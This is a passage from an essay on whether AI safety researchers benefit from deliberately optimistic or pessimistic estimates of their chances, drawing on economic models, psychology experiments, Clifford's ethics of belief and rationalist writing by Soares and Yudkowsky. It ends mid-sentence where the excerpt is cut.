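The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole begin *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002) by quoting the advice James gave his climber, then use a mathematical model to work out when following it helps. Their main argument for optimism is that it can counter procrastination. People have a present bias, so they give the immediate drawbacks of a task more weight than they did when planning ahead. Someone who knows she will be tempted to shirk tomorrow therefore has a reason to make herself more confident by then.

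The model has three dates. On Sunday the researcher plans her week. On Monday she decides whether to work, which takes immediate effort. Later, if the project succeeds, she receives a prize. She multiplies the value of anything that is not immediate by a present-bias factor between 0 and 1. Bénabou and Tirole also include an ordinary discount for the passage of time, which the example below leaves out.

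Let the prize be 100, the effort of working 30 and the present-bias factor 0.5. On Sunday both the effort and the prize lie in the future, so she halves both and her choice doesn't change. She wants to work if the chance of success times 100 is more than 30, so she has to believe the chance is above 0.3. On Monday the effort is immediate, and she halves only the prize. She now works only if the chance times 50 is more than 30, so she has to believe the chance is above 0.6. If she believes the chance is between 0.3 and 0.6, she plans on Sunday to work but doesn't work when Monday comes.

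The table shows what happens if she persuades herself that the chance is above 0.6. It uses the work's value under her long-run plan, which puts no extra weight on Monday's cost.

| True chance | Value of working | With an accurate belief | Effect of believing more than 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −10 | She does not work | She works and loses 10 |
| 0.3 | 0 | She does not work | She works and breaks even |
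| 0.4 | 10 | She does not work | She works and gains 10 |
| 0.7 | 40 | She works | No change |

If her true chance is 40 percent, the false belief gets her to do what she had wanted to do all along, but if it is 20 percent, the belief leads her to do something that even her long-run plan would reject. With these numbers, the researcher with a 30 percent chance is at the boundary between these cases, so convincing herself that her chance is above 60 percent would get her working but gain her nothing.

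An exaggeration of the right size would avoid the loss. Bénabou and Tirole calculate that if Monday's self would believe whatever she was told, the best belief to give her is the true chance divided by the present-bias factor, which here means doubling it. If the true chance is 0.4, she believes 0.8 and works, and if it is 0.2, she believes 0.4 and rightly doesn't. But this requires somebody to know the true chance and calculate the exaggeration from it, whereas the researcher picks 60 because she likes how it feels.

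Some tasks take too much effort for any belief to help. If the effort were 60, Monday's self would need to believe the chance of success was 120 percent, even though the work would still be worth doing at the true chance of 70 percent. She would need a deadline or a colleague waiting for her instead.

### How a person could come to believe it

One way for the researcher to stay confident is to avoid finding out whether her method is promising. Suppose she has not yet run a test that would show this. She thinks it 60 percent likely that the test would put her chance of success at 0.9 and 40 percent likely that it would put it at 0.4. Without the test, her estimate is 0.7, so she works, and the work is worth 40 on average. If she runs the test, she will work after a good result and stop after a bad one, which lowers the average value by 4, to 36.

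Now suppose that a bad result would put the chance at 0.2. Her estimate without the test is 0.62, which is still enough to keep her working, but the work is worth only 32 on average. With the test the average is 36, which is 4 higher, because a bad result leads her to stop when the project is not worth continuing. She therefore needs to know how bad the result might be before she can tell whether to avoid the test.

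Bénabou and Tirole show that news can only help someone who is already too discouraged to work, since she is doing nothing now and a good result might get her started. If the researcher at 30 percent has stopped working, then under their model she has a reason to run more tests.

Another way is to forget bad news after it arrives, for instance by lingering over praise or finding reasons to dismiss a critic. Bénabou and Tirole assume that a person can influence what she remembers and knows that she does this. When she remembers no failures, she has to ask whether there were none or whether she has made herself forget them.

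For example, suppose half of the researcher's projects run into bad news, which leaves them a 0.4 chance of success, while the others have a 0.75 chance. If she always remembers bad news, she works only on the good projects, which is worth 22.5 per project on average. If she forgets half of the bad news, she estimates a chance of about 0.63 whenever she remembers none. That is high enough to keep her working on all the good projects and half of the others, and her average rises to 25. But if she forgets all of it, remembering none gives her no information. She then estimates 0.575 for every project, which is too low for her to work on any of them, including the good ones.

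Forgetting half looks best, but she would find it hard to stop there. Each time she is about to remember a failure, she could gain another 10 by forgetting that one too. If she forgets every failure, she ends up with nothing. Bénabou and Tirole find that people can get stuck in a habit of denying bad news like this, even though they would be better off facing it.

They conclude that looking on the bright side can help people with weak willpower who face very difficult tasks. When tasks are only moderately hard and people have fairly good willpower, it can only harm them. In one version of the model, where the effort a task takes is equally likely to be anything up to a maximum high enough to put the person off, self-deception always leaves the person worse off than honesty.

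All of this assumes that effort adds more to the result when the project is promising, but sometimes it adds less. If a project only has to pass a fixed standard, a researcher who feels sure of passing may relax. Under the model, she then has a reason to underestimate her chances.

### Persisting and choosing

In the examples so far, the researcher decides whether to work on a single project. A bias that helps her there can hurt her when she chooses between projects. Suppose that project A has a 0.4 chance of success and project B has a 0.5 chance, and that each has a prize of 100 and a cost of 30. The expected value of A is then 10, and that of B is 20. She has been working on A and, to keep herself going, has convinced herself that its chance is 0.65. When a colleague invites her to join B, she compares 0.65 with 0.5 and stays with A, even though B is worth twice as much.

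This assumes that she would have worked on B. With the same present bias and an accurate estimate of 0.5, she would have stayed idle there too, and A's 10 would have been better than nothing. But the colleague on B might expect her in the office at nine every morning, which could get her to work without any false belief. If so, her optimism about A has left her 10 worse off.

She could avoid the mistake by raising both estimates equally. At 0.65 for A and 0.75 for B, she would be willing to work on either and would still prefer B, provided that the projects are equally valuable if they succeed and require equal resources. But she is unlikely to be equally hopeful about both. She wants to think well of A because she has to work on it, and she has no such reason to exaggerate the chances of a project that somebody else is running.

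Morton and Paul separate the two situations by applying the higher threshold only to people who have already committed. A student still comparing subjects should judge her chances as an outsider would. But researchers rarely finish choosing. A job offer, a surprising result or a grant renewal can make a researcher compare her project with others again, and by then she has resisted lowering her estimate for months, despite bad news. She can't easily recover the estimate she would have made without committing.

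Her estimate may also affect other people's choices. If she tells a funder that her method has a 65 percent chance of success, the funder may turn down B in order to pay for A, without getting any of the motivation that the inflated estimate gives her. If she were allowed to inflate an estimate for motivation, she would therefore have to keep it to herself and give colleagues and funders the lower number.

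### Comfort and the cost of mistakes

A hopeful belief can also feel good even if it doesn't make anyone work harder. The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker modeled this benefit in *Optimal Expectations* (2005). People enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, so optimism makes the present more pleasant, but it also leads them into worse decisions. In the model, people hold whatever beliefs would give them the highest average well-being over time, taking both effects into account, though they don't have to choose those beliefs consciously.

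Brunnermeier and Parker find that a little optimism is generally better than none. Even a small exaggeration provides comfort, and someone whose estimate is only slightly wrong will still make decisions almost as good as the best ones.

In a simplified example, the best amount of bias falls as the stakes rise. Let *e* be the amount by which a person overestimates the chance of a good outcome, so that 0.05 means five percentage points. Suppose the comfort is worth 0.1*e* and the loss from bad decisions is *se*², where *s* measures the stakes. The net benefit is greatest when a further increase in *e* would add as much loss as comfort. This happens when 0.1 = 2*se*, so the best bias is 0.05/*s*.

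When *s* is 1, the best bias is 0.05, which adds 0.005 of comfort and loses 0.0025 through worse decisions. When *s* is 100, the best bias falls to 0.0005, or a twentieth of a percentage point. Someone who kept a bias of 0.05 at these higher stakes would still gain 0.005 of comfort but would lose 0.25 through worse decisions, fifty times as much.

The square in the formula is reasonable for someone choosing among projects. If she overrates her own project by *e*, she will choose wrongly only when a rival project is better by less than *e*. Doubling her bias roughly doubles the chance of this. It also doubles the average size of the mistake, so the expected loss is about four times as large.

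The result also depends on comfort staying the same when the stakes rise. If both grew a hundredfold, the best bias would still be 0.05. Something like this could be true of AI risk. A person who fears for her children's lives may get far more relief from an optimistic estimate than from believing that her train will be on time.

However, she gets the comfort, while many of the harms from a bad decision in safety work fall on other people. If she counted only the harm to herself, *s* would be small and she could justify a fairly large bias. That justification almost disappears once she also counts everyone who depends on the work, because *s* becomes very large. Nobody knows the right value of *s* for a real safety worker, but it would be odd for someone whose job is to protect other people to leave them out of the calculation.

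### Soares's walled-off beliefs

A researcher might hope to avoid these problems by believing 60 percent while she runs experiments and 30 percent when she chooses between projects. Nate Soares defended something close to this in "Dark Arts of Rationality", a 2014 post on LessWrong. The site is the main forum of the rationalist community, which tries to reason accurately and has had a large influence on AI safety. Soares later led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations.

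Soares argued that a person can sometimes get more done by deliberately keeping a false belief in a separate compartment of the mind. They might work as though convinced that no task was beyond them, while knowing that many are. This differs from ordinary wishful thinking because they adopt the false belief on purpose, to sustain their effort, and still hold the true one. Keeping the false belief separate safeguards the rest of what they think about the world.

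One objection is that people may be unable to adopt a more hopeful estimate at will. James, though sympathetic to faith, thought that nobody could believe by sheer effort that two one-dollar bills add up to a hundred dollars. If the researcher knows that the chance is 30 percent, telling herself it is 60 may not change what she believes. Saying it might still help her get to work, but if it helps without changing her estimate, she does not need permission to bias that estimate. Catherine Rioux, in *Hope as a Source of Grit* (2022), argues that a practical form of hope can support perseverance, partly by directing a person's attention. If she is right, some people could get the benefit Soares wanted without holding a false belief.

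Suppose, though, that the researcher can believe both figures. Morton and Paul criticise accounts that give a person "two sets of books", one for what she believes and one for deciding whether to carry on. They find it hard to see such a person as having a coherent point of view. They add that she could lose years by acting on the more hopeful set when she has other good options and the evidence against her succeeding is strong. Soares could reply that his hopeful set is only for effort, and that she should use the accurate one to decide when to quit.

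That reply assumes that researchers can separate effort from choice, but much of their day mixes the two. Halfway through an experiment, a researcher sees a strange result. It could be a bug in her code that can wait until Friday, or it could be the first sign that her method does not work. Whether she spends the afternoon finding out depends on how likely she thinks the method is to fail, so she needs the accurate estimate. But she is still running experiments, which is when she is supposed to believe the hopeful estimate.

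## Do hopeful or fearful expectations make people work better?

To test whether hope makes people work harder or longer, psychologists have raised or lowered people's expectations before a task and measured what they did next. In the most relevant experiments, hopeful people kept going longer but did not do noticeably better. Some people work well by expecting the worst, and frightening messages have had mixed results.

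### What people recommend

Most people favour optimism when asked. In *Prescribed Optimism*, Armor, Massey and Sackett (2008) had 383 participants imagine someone facing an uncertain outcome, such as an investment, an operation or an application for an academic award. A third of the participants rated which prediction that person should ideally make, from −4 (extremely pessimistic) through 0 (accurate) to +4 (extremely optimistic). Their average answer was 1.12. The effect size (*d*, the average difference divided by the spread of the answers) was 0.93, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. Other participants rated how optimistic people actually are, and their average was only 0.82. Apparently people think that we are already more optimistic than is accurate, and that we should be even more optimistic than we are.

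This doesn't clearly support the researcher who wants to believe 60 percent, because "optimistic" can describe a mood as well as a number. Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Do People Prescribe Optimism, Overoptimism, or Neither?*, gave 331 students similar scenarios. Those who answered the original question again recommended optimism, with an average of 0.37 on a scale from −2 to +2. The others had to say whether the person should underestimate or overestimate the likelihood of success, and they leaned toward underestimating, with an average of −0.23. In a later study, 208 students answered both kinds of question. For at least one scenario, 151 of them recommended feeling optimistic while making an accurate or low estimate. They would presumably advise the researcher to feel optimistic but keep the estimate at 30 percent.

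The people in those scenarios had little control over what happened, whereas the researcher's effort affects her chances. In *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015) studied cases where effort could matter. They told 80 participants someone's true chance of success, between 65 and 75 percent, and asked what that person should believe it was. If the person needed motivation to work hard, participants recommended a belief about 8 points too high. If the person had decisions to make, they recommended one about 2 points too high, which was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy. Participants therefore distinguished persisting from choosing much as Morton and Paul do. In both cases, they recommended adding far less than the 30 points the researcher wants to add.

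### How much optimism helped

People who favor optimism may be wrong about what it does. To test this, Tenney and colleagues gave some participants a short practice test and then told them, at random, that they would probably get either 70 or 30 percent of the real test right. On a test of guessing strangers' ages from photographs, those told 70 percent expected to score 66 percent on average, and those told 30 percent expected 44 percent. This is about as close as a laboratory has come to the researcher's plan, because the two groups' estimates differed for reasons unrelated to ability. Other participants learned how the experiment worked and predicted the scores, with a chance to win a prize for accuracy.

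| Test | People tested | Average score with high expectations | Average score with low expectations | Gap that others predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 102 | 42.7% | 39.4% | 14 points |
| Maths, online | 203 | 45.3% | 44.0% | 12 points |
| Maths, in person | 109 | 54.4% | 54.0% | 29 points |
| Maths, with a third group given no feedback | 301 | 38.4% | 45.0% | 15 points |

The first three gaps are small enough to be due to chance. In the fourth test, the people with low expectations did better, but they had also done better in practice, and the difference was no longer significant once Tenney and colleagues adjusted for that. The group that received no feedback scored 38.9 percent, almost the same as the hopeful group.

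These results don't rule out a benefit from optimism. Given the margin of error in the online maths test, the true gain could be as large as about 7 points, which would matter to a student but is well below the 12 points that people predicted. Tenney and colleagues also told new predictors exactly what each group in the age-guessing test had expected to score. These predictors still expected a gap of 14 points, so the error didn't come from misjudging how hopeful the groups were.

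But a timed test gives people little chance to quit, and the researcher is worried about people quitting. In another experiment, 310 people searched for Waldo, a character hidden in crowded pictures, and could give up on any picture at any time. Tenney and colleagues told some that they would do better than 75 percent of test-takers and the others that they would be in the bottom 25 percent. The hopeful group searched for 15.0 minutes on average and the discouraged group for 12.4 (*d* = 0.31). The hopeful group found an average of 5.57 of the 12 Waldos and the discouraged group 5.29, a difference that could easily be chance (*d* = 0.11). The predictors had expected a gap of about two Waldos.

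The extra time seems to have been less productive than the rest. If the hopeful group had kept finding Waldos at the discouraged group's rate, they would have found about 6.4. Perhaps they spent the extra minutes on pictures where they were never going to find him. A safety researcher can likewise spend another month on an experiment that was not going to work, although some research problems do take a long time to solve.

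This is the best experimental support for the researcher's argument, and it fits Bénabou and Tirole's idea that confidence keeps people from putting off work. But the discouraged group still searched for more than 80 percent as long as the hopeful group, even after hearing that they were bad at it. The experiment also had no group with an accurate estimate, so the gap might have come entirely from false discouragement shortening the search. In that case, the researcher, whose 30 percent estimate is accurate, would gain nothing from raising it to 60.

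An overly hopeful estimate may also do less for workers who have lost hope in most things, and who most need encouragement, than for their cheerful colleagues. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their general optimism before the search, and the encouraging feedback lengthened the search most among those who were already optimistic. Tenney and colleagues had not set out to test this, so the result may not hold up.

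### Expecting success and daydreaming about it

A person can look forward to success by judging it likely (an expectation) or by enjoying the thought of it (a fantasy). In *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, Oettingen and Mayer (2002) measured both in four groups of people and later checked how things turned out. They measured expectations by asking people how likely success was. For fantasies, they asked people in one study how often they had pleasant or unpleasant thoughts about looking for a job. In the second and third studies, people finished a story about the future and rated how positive their thoughts were.

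The table shows the correlation between each way of thinking and success, controlling for the other way of thinking. Correlations run from −1 to 1.

| People | Measure of success | Expectations | Pleasant fantasies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 German students leaving university | Job offers after two years | 0.41 | −0.39 |
| 77 American students with a crush on someone | A relationship about five months later | 0.55 | −0.23 |
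| 117 students on a psychology course | Improvement in grade after the midterm exam | 0.21 | −0.16 |
| Patients having a hip replaced | Movement in the new joint | 0.27 | −0.43 |

People who expected to succeed did better, and people who had pleasant fantasies about success did worse. The first result may not be a reason to raise estimates, because expectations draw on a person's past record, as Oettingen and Mayer point out. Someone who has always done well in interviews expects to get a job and then gets one. This explanation fits the job hunters, since those with high expectations received more offers without sending out more applications. They were probably better candidates, so their success gives a weaker candidate no reason to think that raising her estimate would bring her an offer.

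The job hunters with pleasant fantasies sent out fewer applications, with a correlation of −0.40. Oettingen and Mayer think that daydreamers enjoy success in advance and so feel less need to work for it or to plan for obstacles. That is plausible, but the fantasies were not experimentally assigned, so people who already had little drive may have daydreamed more. The researchers could also reach fewer than half of the original 83 job hunters after two years.

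*Burnout, depression, and AI safety* recommends something close to these fantasies: picturing success for a few minutes a day, for instance by imagining a good outcome from superintelligent AI while brushing one's teeth. Oettingen and Reininger (2016) write that pleasant fantasies reduce effort at least when the route to the goal is challenging, as it is here. But the post addresses people who mostly picture failure, and the exercise is meant to balance that. Oettingen and Mayer did not select participants for hopelessness. Two minutes of relief might help a hopeless person start work, even if an hour of it would keep her from starting.

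The advice would be safer if the researcher spent her two minutes picturing how she will rerun the failed experiment. Oettingen and Mayer describe other research in which people who imagined the tedious steps towards a goal, such as a good grade, worked harder and did better than people who imagined achieving it.

A researcher could picture success and then think about what stands in the way. In *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals* (2005), Oettingen, Mayer and colleagues report that this exercise brings people's commitment closely in line with how likely they think they are to succeed. It therefore works better with an accurate estimate. If she overestimated her project's chance of success at 60 percent, she would commit to it more firmly than its real chances justified.

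### People who work well by expecting the worst

Some people prepare for a test or a talk by imagining everything that could go wrong. The psychologists Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor called them defensive pessimists. These people have usually done well in the past, but they set low expectations and use their anxiety as a reason to prepare. The first of two experiments in Norem and Cantor's *Defensive pessimism* (1986) indicated that low expectations can keep anxiety from becoming debilitating. In the second, people did worse when the experimenters interfered with the strategy, and reassurance alone can interfere with it.

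Seery, West and colleagues (2008) studied what defensive pessimists feel while they work, in *The effects of negative reflection for defensive pessimists*. From 677 students they picked 27 defensive pessimists and 31 others, all with good academic records. Before a word puzzle test, each student wrote about the test going badly, the test going well, or something relaxing, such as reading a favourite book. The test had 12 items with 15 seconds for each, and students could leave items blank.

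Defensive pessimists who imagined failure got a higher percentage of their attempts right than those who did the relaxing exercise (*d* = 1.04). Only 17 percent of them made any wrong guesses, compared with 80 percent of those who relaxed. The number of correct answers did not differ reliably, so imagining failure seems to have made them more careful without helping them solve more puzzles. Each condition had an average of nine defensive pessimists, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

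More care could help a lot in some safety work. Someone who tests whether a model is dangerous may do more harm by wrongly declaring it safe than by reporting that she can't tell. A researcher looking for new ideas, though, may need to make many bad guesses.

The improvement was unpleasant for the people who made it. Seery and colleagues measured heart and blood-vessel activity during the test, and the defensive pessimists showed the strongest signs of threat after imagining failure. They were still anxious when they started, and they appear to have worked well because of it. People can tolerate that for a three-minute test, but nobody has shown that a person can do it every working day for five years, and therapists describe safety workers whose constant sense of emergency ended in burnout.

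Defensive pessimism does not clearly involve a pessimistic estimate either. Seery and colleagues identified defensive pessimists with a questionnaire, and one of its items describes expecting the worst "even though I know I will probably do OK". Someone who agrees with that item has an accurate estimate of their chances but uses a lower one as a working assumption when preparing. The policy analyst could likewise plan for a catastrophe in detail while leaving his p(doom) at 20 percent.

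The strategy helps anxious people in particular. Norem told the Globe and Mail that they do better with it than when they try to be optimistic (Wellesley College, *Professor Julie Norem talks with the Globe and the Globe and Mail*, 2013). The other students in Seery and colleagues' experiment tended to do slightly worse after imagining failure, though that could be chance. A team leader who opened every meeting with a list of ways the project could fail might help some of the team and discourage the rest. Telling everybody that success was likely could hinder the people the list helped and help the others.

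Sweeny, Carroll and Shepperd, in *Is Optimism Always Best?*, write that people generally seem to be optimistic but become less so when the outcome is important or when they expect to learn it soon. They argue that optimism prepares people to take opportunities, while its absence prepares them for setbacks. The researcher may find that her comforting estimate of 60 percent falls in the week before her results come in.

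### Fear and the belief that one can act

The evidence on fear comes mostly from health campaigns. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute among campaign designers about whether frightening messages work. Opponents say these messages make people defensive and work only in rare cases, while supporters say the messages improve attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

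One influential theory, the extended parallel process model, allows for both results. As *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarises it, people facing a threat deal with the danger if they believe that a remedy works and that they can use it. Otherwise, they deal with their fear by avoiding the subject, playing down the threat or rejecting the message.

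Doubling his p(doom) to 40 percent may not speed the analyst up as he hopes, because it would not give him any more confidence in his policy work and could easily give him less. If he already doubts that his briefings change anything, the theory predicts that more fear will lead him to read the news or turn to some easier task. He might do better to find out whether anyone reads the briefings.

In the research so far, fear changes what people say more reliably than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions and led people to look for information and recommend vaccination to others. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people took up a tetanus vaccine. One study isn't enough to settle whether fear changes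 behaviour.

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) reported an experiment comparing 11 interventions on climate change in 63 countries. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, which analyses data from 51,224 participants in 60 countries, explains that participants were randomly given one of the interventions or, for comparison, a passage from a literary text. They could then support tree planting by doing a tedious task, checking numbers for particular combinations. A gloomy message made people more willing to share climate information but reduced the effort they put into the task.

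If a gloomy estimate affects safety workers in the same way, a team whose members raised their p(doom) to motivate themselves would talk more about the danger and get less done. They might not notice, because alarmed conversation feels like commitment to the people having it.

Intuition is a poor guide to what will motivate people. Environmental agencies widely promote carbon footprint calculators, reasonably expecting that people who see the harm they do will do less of it. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) tested this kind of feedback against other methods and found that it did not change behaviour. The people who predicted a large benefit from optimism in Tenney and colleagues' experiments made a similar mistake. A safety worker's sense that she gets more done when she sees a 60 percent chance of a good outcome (a p(doom) of 40 percent) could also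 be wrong, especially since she may be more hopeful on days when the work is already going well.

### From puzzles to years of safety work

Searching for Waldo took about a quarter of an hour, whereas a safety project can take years. Small effects might add up over that time. If a hopeful estimate added 20 percent to a researcher's hours, she would do an extra year's work every five years. But the effect could also wear off. The participants heard one encouraging remark and finished before anything could contradict it, while the researcher gets new results every month and would have to keep explaining them away. Oettingen and Mayer followed people for two years, but without trying to change their expectations.

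The studies also measure effort better than judgement. Anyone with good reason to start a Waldo puzzle has good reason to finish it, and participants never had to decide whether to look for something else, as researchers often must.

Whose success is at stake matters too. Most of the experiments concern a person's own test score, job or recovery, which is fairly similar to the researcher's estimate for her own method. They are less comparable to a p(doom), because that outcome depends on companies, governments and thousands of other people. Even the public, which overrates optimism, expects it to help less when a person has little control. In a further experiment by Tenney and colleagues, 305 participants thought optimism added about 3 points to someone's chance of success when the person had a lot of control, and only half a point when she had little.

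The climate experiment comes closest to testing how people respond to a collective danger, but its participants were members of the public who read a message and then chose whether to spend a few minutes on a task. Safety workers have already chosen the problem, know far more about it and are paid to work on it. A gloomy message might discourage them less, since they have colleagues and a next step to take. It might also have no further effect, because most of them have been hearing it for years.

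## Why do many in the field refuse comforting beliefs?

The experiments don't rule out a small benefit from a hopeful estimate, but many people in AI safety think holding one has serious drawbacks. The rationalist community around LessWrong has been especially strict about refusing comforting beliefs, although its oldest argument for doing so comes from W. K. Clifford, the Victorian mathematician whom James was trying to answer.

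### Clifford's shipowner

Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) describes a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship. He suspects it needs an expensive overhaul, and the thought makes him unhappy. So he reminds himself that it has come through many storms, trusts in Providence and stops doubting the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

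Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". He would have been just as guilty if the ship had reached port, because his guilt depends on how he came by his belief. Whether an estimate is motivated also depends on how the person came by it, so the researcher's 60 percent would be wrong by Clifford's standard even if her method turned out to work.

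Clifford blames the shipowner for his belief as well as for letting the ship sail. The owner could have been certain that the ship was sound and still have paid for an inspection, but Clifford argues that a person who holds a strong belief, or even wishes to hold one, cannot investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. The researcher who wants to believe 60 will also design the next test of her method, and she may make it easy.

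The rule applies to dark beliefs too. In another of Clifford's examples, agitators on an island accuse a religious group of stealing children. They haven't investigated the charge fairly, and a commission finds the group innocent. Clifford thinks the agitators would have been no more honourable if the group had been guilty. He would therefore object to the policy analyst's estimate of 40 percent as much as to the researcher's estimate of 60 percent.

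Unlike the shipowner, whose comforting belief saved him work, the researcher is supposed to work harder because of hers. If he had convinced himself that the ship was rotten, he would have overhauled it and nobody would have drowned. The researcher's position becomes much more like his once other people rely on her method. If she tells an AI company that her deception detector works, and the company releases a model because of that, the model's users are in the same position as the emigrants on his ship.

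Clifford defends his rule mostly by pointing to harm of this kind. People pass on their beliefs whenever they talk. A man who believes whatever pleases him teaches his friends to tell him pleasant falsehoods, and a society of such people would lose the habit of testing what they hear. Clifford compares this to theft, where the loss of property matters less than people becoming thieves.

But if the rule depends on the harm that false beliefs do, it needs a practical defence, which might fail in a particular case. Clifford says that no belief is without effect on other people, but this doesn't show that the effect is always bad. One could still defend a rule without exceptions by arguing that people would misjudge the exceptions. Suppose a person could adopt any of ten comforting beliefs, eight of which would each do 1 unit of good and two of which would each do 20 units of harm. If she could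 tell them apart, she would adopt only the eight and gain 8 units. If she couldn't, adopting all ten would lose 32, so she would do better to refuse them all.

Clifford's rule against believing on insufficient evidence still allows people to work on long shots. He thinks we often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence is too weak to justify belief, because acting gets us better evidence. A researcher who puts her chance of success at 30 percent can therefore run her next experiment without breaking the rule.

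### The Litany of Gendlin

Rationalists have a short text, the *Litany of Gendlin*, for moments when the truth is unwelcome. Its seven lines, as given on the Alignment Forum, begin, "What is true is already so. Owning up to it doesn't make it worse." It ends by claiming that people can stand what is true because they are already enduring it.

According to LessWrong's *Talk:Litany of Gendlin* (2011), the words of the litany come from *Focusing*, a book by the philosopher and psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin, where they were not written as a poem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the most influential writer on LessWrong, quoted them in *You Can Face Reality* (2007). They have since become part of the community's ritual. Secular Solstice's *Letting Go Without Giving Up*, a speech about accepting death, quotes them and assumes that many in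 the audience already know them.

The opening lines hold for any fact that a belief cannot change. If the researcher's method has a fatal flaw, the flaw was there before she found it, and finding it can only help her decide what to do. The lines apply less well to James's climber, because his confidence affects whether he clears the gap.

The litany's ending is weaker. A researcher with a doomed method has already been enduring the flaw, but learning about it is new and might leave her too discouraged to work. Some people carry on after bad news, and others fall apart. The litany may help someone learn to carry on, but it isn't evidence that she already can.

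### Can anyone tell when a bias is safe?

In 2007 the economist Tyler Cowen suggested that bias can be useful. Yudkowsky wrote in *Human Evil and Muddled Thinking* that he was "continually aghast" at intelligent people who thought overcoming bias unimportant. He followed this on 14 September with *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)*, which argues against the idea that a person could choose when to be rational.

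Yudkowsky argues that to choose well whether to adopt a comforting false belief, a person would first need an accurate view of her situation, so that she could work out what the belief would do to her. She would then have to forget the accurate view, and also forget having forgotten it. If she never forms the accurate view, she is choosing blindly. He gives the example of drivers who overrate their skill. They worry much less, and perhaps don't bother with a seat belt, until one of them crashes. A driver can't tell whether the peace of mind is worth the danger unless she knows how well she really drives, and by then she no longer overrates herself.

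This is a strong objection to the researcher's plan, but it overstates how much she has to know. In the example based on Bénabou and Tirole's model, an inflated estimate starts to help once her true chance of success passes 30 percent. She would only need to know that her chance was comfortably above that point, but her evidence puts it at exactly 30 percent.

General evidence that a bias helps could also replace self-knowledge. If a large trial showed that marathon runners who overestimate their fitness finish sooner and are injured no more often, a runner could adopt the bias without first measuring her own fitness. Safety workers have no such trial. The closest evidence is an experiment in which people who received encouragement searched longer for Waldo but did not find him significantly more often.

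Yudkowsky also doubted that people could do the forgetting at all, but the evidence is partly against him. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) reviews experiments in which people received several rounds of accurate information about how their IQ compared with other people's. They adjusted their estimates too little after bad news and by closer to the right amount after good news. Some then paid to avoid learning their exact score. So people do underweight unwelcome evidence they have seen, though few would say they had decided to.

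The selection argument depends on where people deceive themselves, and they seem to do it where the truth would hurt, with little regard for whether the deception is safe. The bias in these experiments disappeared when the rank was random and so revealed nothing about the person. Bénabou also describes mutual fund managers who traded more confidently after a good year but no less confidently after a bad one, and whose extra trading hurt their later results. Many people refuse tests for HIV or for a genetic risk of cancer, even anonymous ones, although the result could save their lives. A researcher who feels drawn to 60 percent has learned that 30 is painful, but not how much harm believing 60 would do.

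### How one false belief leads to others

Yudkowsky argues in *Dark Side Epistemology* that because facts are connected, the researcher will need other false beliefs to protect her false estimate, even if she has picked her moment well and the estimate is harmless in itself. He describes how creationists who deny that humans evolved must also misdescribe the theory of evolution, and then what scientists mean by a theory. Their false claims spread from a particular fact to general laws, and then to the rules of reasoning.

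The same thing can happen with numbers. Say the researcher's honest estimate was 40 percent before this month's two failed experiments and 30 percent after them. Her odds fell from 0.67 to 0.43, so the failures should multiply anyone's odds by about 0.64. If she now believes 60 percent and accepts that the failures count, she must also believe that her chance was 70 percent before them. She might explain the 70 percent by believing that methods like hers usually work. But then she should also raise her estimate for a colleague's similar method, and she may recommend that method to a funder.

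She could avoid this by deciding that the failures don't count. A colleague then asks why not, and she says that small experiments reveal little about such methods. He points out that last year she was delighted when a small experiment succeeded. She might reply that early research can't be judged by results at all, but that rule would let her dismiss any evidence against any project.

Clifford similarly wrote that no belief can be isolated from the rest, and that each one "prepares us to receive more of its like".

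Yudkowsky qualifies the argument by writing that an ordinary false belief need not do lasting damage if the person drops it on discovering the mistake. The danger comes from a belief that she thinks she ought to protect. The argument therefore applies directly to a licence to be wrong, which gives someone a reason to avoid evidence against her method that would otherwise lead her to correct it.

The best reply is that many false beliefs have few connections to other beliefs. A chemist who is sure every August that her football team will win the league does not become a worse chemist. Yudkowsky's essay accidentally includes an example of loosely connected facts. He wrote that a geologist might catch someone who claimed that a pebble from a driveway came from a beach. A geologist replied that most driveway pebbles do come from beaches, so nobody could tell, and Yudkowsky added a footnote admitting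 this. Soares's proposal to isolate a useful false belief depends on finding one with as few connections as the claim about the pebble.

A researcher would struggle to isolate a comforting estimate of her own method's chances from the rest of her thinking, because new evidence about the method arrives every month and she uses the same knowledge to judge other people's work. She could more easily isolate a belief about something outside her expertise, such as how the next election will affect AI policy, as long as nobody asks her advice on it.

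### "Death With Dignity" and convenient assumptions

Yudkowsky's best-known attack on comforting beliefs is a LessWrong post from 1 April 2022, titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He suggested that readers instead try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, by which he meant improving its odds of survival, however little.

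The April Fool's Day date left many readers unsure whether Yudkowsky was serious. According to an explanation that he and Soares endorsed, only the title and the last answer, in which he tells an imaginary questioner that the whole thing is an April Fool's joke, were jokes. The rest was his honest opinion, apart from loose phrasing such as a "0%" chance of survival. MIRI had not given up or made the attitude a policy, and its staff did not all share his outlook. In a survey about a year earlier, five of its researchers gave estimates of the chance of disaster ranging from 66 to 98 percent.

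Much of the post is about one way of escaping bad news. The questioner has a clever scheme for saving the world, but there are good arguments that it can't work. He asks whether he should act as though those arguments are wrong, since everybody will die anyway if they are right.

There is one situation in which he should. Let C be the convenient assumption that the scheme is workable, and compare the scheme with some more ordinary plan. The scheme's advantage, measured in the chance of survival, is

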